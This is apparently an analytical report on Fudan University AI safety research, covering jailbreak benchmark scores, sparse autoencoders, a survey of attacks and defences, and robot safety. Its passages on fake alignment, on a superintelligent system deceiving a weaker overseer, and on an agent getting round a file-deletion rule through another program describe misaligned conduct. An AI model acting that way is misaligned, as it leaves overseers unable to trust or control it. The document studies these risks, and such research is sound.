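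The attack tests provide more direct evidence about language. Under one attack, Grok's safe rate was 97 per cent in English and 3 per cent in Chinese.

The compliance ranking has some outside support. A Stanford benchmark put earlier models from the same companies in the same order, with GPT-5 at 0.93, Qwen3 at 0.79, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.74 and Grok 4 at 0.40, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025).

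The image generators' results depend on how "safe" is defined. Under attack, Nano Banana Pro had an average worst-case safe rate of 54 per cent and Seedream 4.5 had 19.67 per cent, but these figures leave out refusals. Under the stronger of the two attacks, Seedream produced harmful images less often than Nano Banana Pro for nudity (12 against 25 per cent) and violence (19 against 25 per cent), but it produced hateful images far more often (84 against 33 per cent).

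The report's January scores are for a generation of models that newer ones have since replaced. By August 2026, *aiXamine* (2026) had results for Qwen3.5, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) included Grok 4.20 and 4.3.

### Sparse autoencoders

Fudan researchers also study the activity inside models, whereas jailbreak tests measure only what a model produces. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. Jiang is the eleventh of twelve authors, and the contact authors are Zhengfu He and Xipeng Qiu, so this is less clearly Jiang's project than the jailbreak studies.

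The method starts from a hypothesis called superposition. A model may represent more concepts than it has neurons, in which case a single neuron would respond to several unrelated things and be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. It has an encoder and a decoder:

**f(x) = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)**

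**x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec**

Here x is the model's activity at one point, a list of 4,096 numbers, and f(x) is the list of feature strengths. The autoencoder learns the matrices W and the offsets b. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then computes x̂, an approximation of x, from the features, and training reduces the difference between the two. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to x̂.

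These equations don't by themselves keep the number of active features small. Older versions add a penalty for activity, whereas *Llama Scope* uses a Top-K rule:

**f(x) = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc))**

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. He and colleagues used K = 50 and ranked features by their contribution to the reconstruction, measured as each feature's strength multiplied by the length of its decoder column. After training, they replaced the rule with a fixed threshold that lets through 50 features on average. More features can then be active on a passage that needs them, and a feature no longer switches off just because others are stronger.

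The team trained 256 autoencoders, eight for each of the model's 32 layers. Three types were trained on the output of the attention step, the output of the feed-forward step (the MLP), and the running total after both. A fourth type, called a transcoder, predicts the MLP's output from its input. Each type came in two widths, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features. The team released them all publicly so that other researchers wouldn't have to repeat the training.

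In tests on three layers, Top-K reduced the number of active features from about 150 to 50 without reducing reconstruction quality. The wider autoencoders also found more specific features. One responded only to Brexit, while the closest match in a narrower autoencoder responded to historical movements in general.

To see whether the features made sense, the team sampled 768 of them and had GPT-4o describe and score each one from the 20 passages that activated it most. A manual check of some of these features found about 10 per cent uninterpretable. The other 90 per cent may include features with only a loose theme, because the manual check didn't separate these from features with a consistent meaning. Neither check covered passages that activated a feature weakly.

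The reconstruction also loses information that the model uses. When the team replaced the activity at one middle layer with the autoencoder's version, the base model's text-prediction loss rose by 0.162. The chat model's loss on chat data rose by 0.090. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these increases correspond to rises of about 18 per cent and 9 per cent in perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. He and colleagues warn that the smaller rise may only mean that chat data is less sensitive to the change. Still, autoencoders trained on the base model remained usable on the chat model, the version developers train to refuse requests.

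He and colleagues' version of the superposition hypothesis also assumes that each concept corresponds to one direction in the model's activity. They mention counterexamples, citing Csordás and colleagues (2024) on recurrent neural networks that store sequences non-linearly, but still consider the hypothesis a valuable framework. The decoder can only add fixed directions together, so it may split a concept that doesn't fit this pattern among several features or miss part of it.

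## What Jiang and his co-authors say safety research should do

Jiang's group set out its view of the field in *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 574 technical papers on attacks against large models and defences for them. The researchers posted the first version in February 2025, published the survey in the journal *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security* in September 2025, and posted a revision in April 2026.

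The survey covers six kinds of model: image models, language models, models that learn to match images with text, vision-language models, diffusion models (which generate pictures and video) and agents (which use a large model to plan and carry out tasks with tools). It sorts attacks into ten types, including adversarial examples, backdoors, jailbreaks, prompt injection (hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page) and energy-latency attacks (making a model waste computing power).

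The journal lists 48 authors, 13 of them at Fudan. According to the statement of contributions, Jiang initiated the project, secured resources, guided its scientific direction and supervised the final review. Xingjun Ma designed the structure and wrote the chapter on open challenges, which contains nearly all the recommendations. The opinions are therefore primarily Ma's, though Jiang endorsed them when he and the other authors approved the manuscript.

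### What attacks and tests are for

Ma and colleagues think too much research stops at breaking a model. A successful attack shows that a fault exists, but not what the fault is. A developer who blocks only that attack leaves the fault in place for the next one. So they want researchers to explain why each new attack works, what previously unknown weakness it reveals and whether other kinds of model share that weakness. The group's attack on vision transformers comes close, because it gave some indication of where the shared weakness lies.

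The advice assumes that explaining a weakness helps researchers fix it, which is doubtful. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, requires no theory of why those examples work, yet Ma and colleagues say it is widely regarded as the most effective defence against them. A good explanation can also fail to suggest an easy fix, as with the account of adversarial examples as many tiny effects adding up. And attacks that explain nothing are still useful when they break a defence that people were relying on. The advice is most convincing for attacks on undefended models, where one more success adds little.

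Their second argument is about tests. Most safety benchmarks are fixed sets of prompts that have been public for a long time, so developers can train on them and attackers can study them. A high score may then reflect familiarity with the test. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of harmful prompts safely, but its developer has trained it on 70 per cent of the prompts in a public benchmark, and it now handles all of those safely. Its score will be:

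**0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88 per cent**

Ma and colleagues suggest publishing only the "seeds" of a test and a procedure for generating new prompts from them. They also suggest treating evaluation as a game in which an attacking model learns through reinforcement learning to find the target model's weak points.

Both remedies make scores harder to compare. If one model is tested on March's prompts and another on June's, a five-point gap may come from the prompts, and an attacker that adapts to its target gives every model a different test. Fixed public tests also give false assurance only when a model does well. A model that fails a public test it could have practised on probably has a serious safety problem, so the low benchmark scores in the January 2026 safety report are more informative than the high ones. These are reasons to keep fixed tests, with some of them private, and add changing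 tests alongside them.

Ma and colleagues also object to relying on the attack success rate, because it counts trivial and disastrous failures equally. For free-form answers, it also depends on an imperfect judge. One way around this is to test agents that can take only a limited set of actions, since it is much easier to establish whether an agent deleted a file than whether a paragraph was harmful.

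### Alignment and the case for defence

In the survey, Ma and colleagues give two reasons for calling safety alignment "not a cure-all." A model may score well on safety tests without having learned the principles behind them, which they call fake alignment. Advanced attacks also still work on models with extensive safety training, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The researchers conclude that alignment has to go deeper than a model's first few words of refusal, and that developers should attack it during training to make it stronger.

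The first premise describes a problem of alignment and the second a problem of robustness, and fixing one may not help with the other. The conclusion is also easy to accept as stated, since no single defence stops everything. It is harder to say how much of the remaining risk better alignment could remove.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) has some relevant figures. The researchers compared how often Google's Gemma models refused when queried directly and when they ran as an agent. These are the results on one benchmark about bias:

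| Model size (parameters) | Refusals, queried directly | Refusals, as an agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 94% | 37% | 57 points |
| 4 billion | 97% | 57% | 40 points |
| 12 billion | 97% | 63% | 34 points |
| 27 billion | 96% | 73% | 23 points |

Safety training that worked in direct use didn't fully carry over, which supports Ma and colleagues' argument. The gap more than halved as the models grew. The researchers who reported these figures conclude that scale alone cannot close it, but four models from one family aren't enough to tell where the trend ends.

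In the same figures, the added ability of a larger model reduced vulnerability, which complicates the survey's claim that agents become more vulnerable as they become more capable. An agent with more tools does give attackers more ways in, and a fault in its vision model can pass to the language model that plans its actions.

Ma and colleagues mainly recommend moving research effort to defence. They counted roughly 344 papers on attacks (60 per cent) and 230 on defences (40 per cent). This imbalance worries them because attacks are improving faster than safeguards.

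A count of papers is weak evidence that defence research is neglected. An attack can be published if it works once, whereas a defence should hold against every attack its designers can think of, so the same effort will produce fewer defence papers. Companies may also keep their defences to themselves. Nobody has shown that research should be split evenly between attacks and defences.

The balance between attacks and defences also depends on how the survey classifies papers. For robots and other embodied agents, it lists 13 attacks and 4 defences. Five of the 13 come under "red teaming", and some of these are closer to ordinary tests, such as X-ICM, which assesses how well robots adapt to different tasks. Without those five, there are 8 attacks and 4 defences. For adversarial examples against vision transformers, the survey lists 17 attacks and 13 defences, so any neglect of defences varies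 by area.

Adding more defences may not improve protection. The survey describes AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark in which coding agents read papers about defences, analyse the source code and work out attacks. The agents broke a variety of defences, including some based on adversarial training. The field therefore needs defences that have survived serious attacks, which requires research on attacks.

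The group's papers from 2025 and 2026 include an attack (*IDEATOR*), a defence (*NAP-Tuning*) and an evaluation (the January safety report). These three are too small a sample of the laboratory's output to show whether the group has shifted its work to follow its own advice.

Jiang and his co-authors also say in the survey that a practical defence should work on many kinds of model, need no access to their internals, use little computation and adapt to new attacks. *BlueSuffix*, the group's defence against jailbreaks, does well on the first two requirements. It is less clear that it uses little computation, since every picture goes through a diffusion model and every prompt through a language model. The group's method for removing backdoors fails the second requirement because it needs the model's weights. This matters mainly to companies that build on someone else's model, since a developer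 cleaning its own model already has the weights.

Some of the proposed defences have drawbacks that the survey doesn't discuss. Ma and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model could give deliberately nonsensical answers to people seeking illegal advice. A refusal would be safer, because a pharmacist whose question about a lethal dose looked suspicious might not realise the answer was nonsense.

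*A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) treats agent security as a matter of engineering the whole system, because agents mix instructions with data, keep memories and rely on other agents that may be hostile. On this view, making each model more robust would leave much of the problem unsolved. Ma and colleagues' chapter on agents already covers memory, tools and communication between agents, so the two surveys differ more in where they would start than in substance.

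### The Oversight Paradox

The challenges chapter also considers superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Ma and colleagues reason as follows:

1. No system, human or AI, can be both superintelligent and inherently trustworthy.
2. An external overseer must therefore monitor a superintelligent system and intervene when necessary.
3. An overseer less intelligent than the system would risk being easily deceived.
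4. The overseer must therefore be at least as intelligent as the system.

But then the overseer is superintelligent too, and by the first premise it can't be trusted without an overseer of its own. Ma and colleagues call this the "Oversight Paradox".

The third premise is the weak one, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may have to try 22 primes before reaching 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A skilled solver is no more likely than a poor one to get a wrong answer past that check.

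Proof checkers apply the same idea to mathematics. In a formal proof, every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. One such rule allows the line "B" if "A" and "if A then B" have already appeared. The checker compares patterns line by line, without using the meaning of the statements. It could not have found the proof, but if the program is free of bugs, it rejects every invalid step. Even if a superintelligent author wrote a false proof that fooled every mathematician, the checker would reject it, because it tests only whether each line follows the rules.

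So an overseer can sometimes be less intelligent than what it oversees, but only if someone can state exactly what they want and the system supplies evidence that a simple program can check. "This robot will never injure anyone" isn't exact enough. Engineers could describe the robot and its room mathematically and ask for a proof that the arm stays out of a certain space, but the proof would apply only to the room as they described it. If they left out a door, the proof wouldn't cover a child who runs in through it. Ma and colleagues' warning is fair when an overseer has to judge the quality of advice or a long-term plan, because there may be nothing a program can check.

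Many practical cases fall in between, including two from the survey. GuardAgent monitors another agent and writes code that enforces safety requirements on its actions. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and verifies each action against them. If a rule forbids an agent to delete files in a certain folder, a basic permission check can enforce it however clever the agent is. But a cleverer agent is more likely to find a route that the rule doesn't mention, such as getting another program to delete the files, so writing good rules still takes intelligence.

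An overseer can also have advantages other than intelligence. It may be able to inspect the system's internal activity, rerun the system on altered inputs, or spend a week reviewing a decision the system made in a second. These advantages don't guarantee that the overseer will catch a deception, but the third premise doesn't account for them.

Ma and colleagues list other approaches to superintelligence, including a safety switch that puts a model into an ultra-safe mode and "safety experts" inside a model, to which it would send risky requests. Both require something to recognise the danger first, so a well-disguised request might never reach the expert.

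### Robots

Most of the threats in the survey are digital, but Ma and colleagues expect robots to bring physical ones. Harmful text usually does damage through a person or program that acts on it, and a filter can block it before anyone sees it. A robot arm can do damage directly by moving, and nobody can retract the movement. There is also less time to check a robot's output. A two-second delay is tolerable in a chatbot, but an arm moving at one metre per second travels two metres in that time.

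A chatbot can refuse to answer when it detects a possible problem, but a robot helping someone out of bed may have no equally safe option, since stopping halfway could cause a fall. Xiao Xuangan, a researcher at the security platform GeekCon, argued in Xinmin Weekly (2025) that manufacturers must fit robots with an emergency stop that makes them collapse on the spot, because people can't walk up to a hijacked machine and unplug it. That makes sense for a robot that is attacking someone, but less so for one carrying a patient.

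Robots can also be attacked in more ways than chatbots. The China Computer Federation's report on a 2025 workshop about embodied AI security lists hardware, software, algorithms and data as possible targets. But attacking a robot is harder in one respect, because text that it can't carry out does nothing. POEX, an attack covered in *Safety at Scale*, therefore optimises its prompts to produce instructions that a robot can execute, and RoboPAIR uses a second model to discard prompts that don't fit the robot's control interface.

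On the defence side, the survey describes SafeVLA, which builds safety into training with a constrained Markov decision process. In its standard form, this kind of training solves:

**maximise E[R] over π, subject to E[C] ≤ b**

Here π is the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. R is the reward for doing the task, C is the cost of unsafe events such as collisions, b is the highest average cost allowed, and E is the average over many runs. Training usually turns the limit into a penalty:

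**min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of E[R] − λ · (E[C] − b)**

If the robot exceeds the limit, λ rises and increases the penalty for unsafe actions until the policy changes. This has an advantage over subtracting a fixed penalty for each collision, because the designers choose the limit directly and don't have to guess the right penalty.

But the limit applies to an average. If a run with a collision counts as 1, other runs count as 0 and the limit b is 0.01, the robot is allowed a collision in one run out of a hundred, or ten a day at a thousand runs a day. The average also covers the situations in training, whereas an attacker looks for the worst situation available. This kind of training therefore deals with ordinary accidents better than with the deliberate attacks that most of the group's research is about.

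Fudan's own work on robots is now based at the Institute of Trustworthy Embodied Artificial Intelligence, which aims to create systems that explore and learn from the physical world while adhering to human values. The institute launched in January 2025 and offered researchers salaries of 600,000 yuan (about $82,000) to more than 1 million yuan a year, according to the Shanghai government's *Fudan University moves to recruit global AI research talent* (2025). The university formally unveiled it on 31 March, along with four laboratories run jointly with companies. One of them, with Shanghai Baosight Software, is to develop robots that can withstand the heat of steel plants, according to China Daily's *Fudan University unveils embodied AI institute* (2025).

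In January 2026 the institute also hosted the unveiling of the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Multimodal Embodied Intelligence, according to the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory.

### Governance proposals

Most of the governance proposals in *Safety at Scale* are meant to give researchers better access and help them work together. Ma and colleagues want AI companies to offer a dedicated safety API through which outside researchers could test a model with hostile inputs without disturbing ordinary users. They also call for open-source safety tools, international alliances to develop shared benchmarks, cross-border data sharing, joint research programmes and competitions.

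A safety API would help researchers test the model itself. Commercial services often block malicious prompts before they reach the model, so an outside test may measure the filter more than the model. Researchers would still need to test the model with its filter as well, because that is what the public uses. The survey doesn't say who should set the terms of access. Unless a regulator set them, the company would decide who gets access and which version they see.

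Its most specific proposal on regulation is to use AI agents to audit models automatically for compliance with laws and policies. This could work well for clear requirements, such as labelling generated images. But many legal terms, like "reasonable" or "appropriate", require judgement, and an auditor applying them faces the Oversight Paradox, in which a more capable model might mislead the auditor, and the auditor itself needs auditing. The governance proposals do not include a licensing scheme, a limit on capabilities or a pause in development.

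### Jiang's own statements

Jiang's remarks in his own name are mostly about building robots and institutions. When Fudan unveiled the embodied AI institute, he told the news service Yicai that it would work on basic models, data engines, embodied interaction, "ontology development" and trustworthy mechanisms (Jin, 1 April 2025). ("Ontology" is probably a translation of 本体, which in robotics means the robot's body.) Safety falls under one of these five directions, trustworthy mechanisms. He said the institute would concentrate on humanoid robots for manufacturing and for elderly care at home. In his view, existing factory robots could do only simple, repetitive tasks, and going further would require better coordination between a robot's mechanics and its decision-making.

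On 20 April 2025, Fudan's newspaper quoted Jiang as dean of the new robotics college (Zhao 2025, *创新学院+5，高质量推进学校新工科建设*). He spoke about planning undergraduate and postgraduate training together, finding the most suitable teacher for every course and recruiting leading researchers from around the world, but he didn't discuss safety.

The Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory reports that *Study Times* published a signed article by Jiang titled "Firmly Seize the Initiative in AI Governance" on 31 December 2025. The Central Party School of the Chinese Communist Party runs the newspaper, according to Fudan's news site. Jiang has therefore addressed governance publicly, but the title doesn't show which rules he favours. His two statements from April 2025 don't address catastrophic risk, regulation or a pause in AI development.
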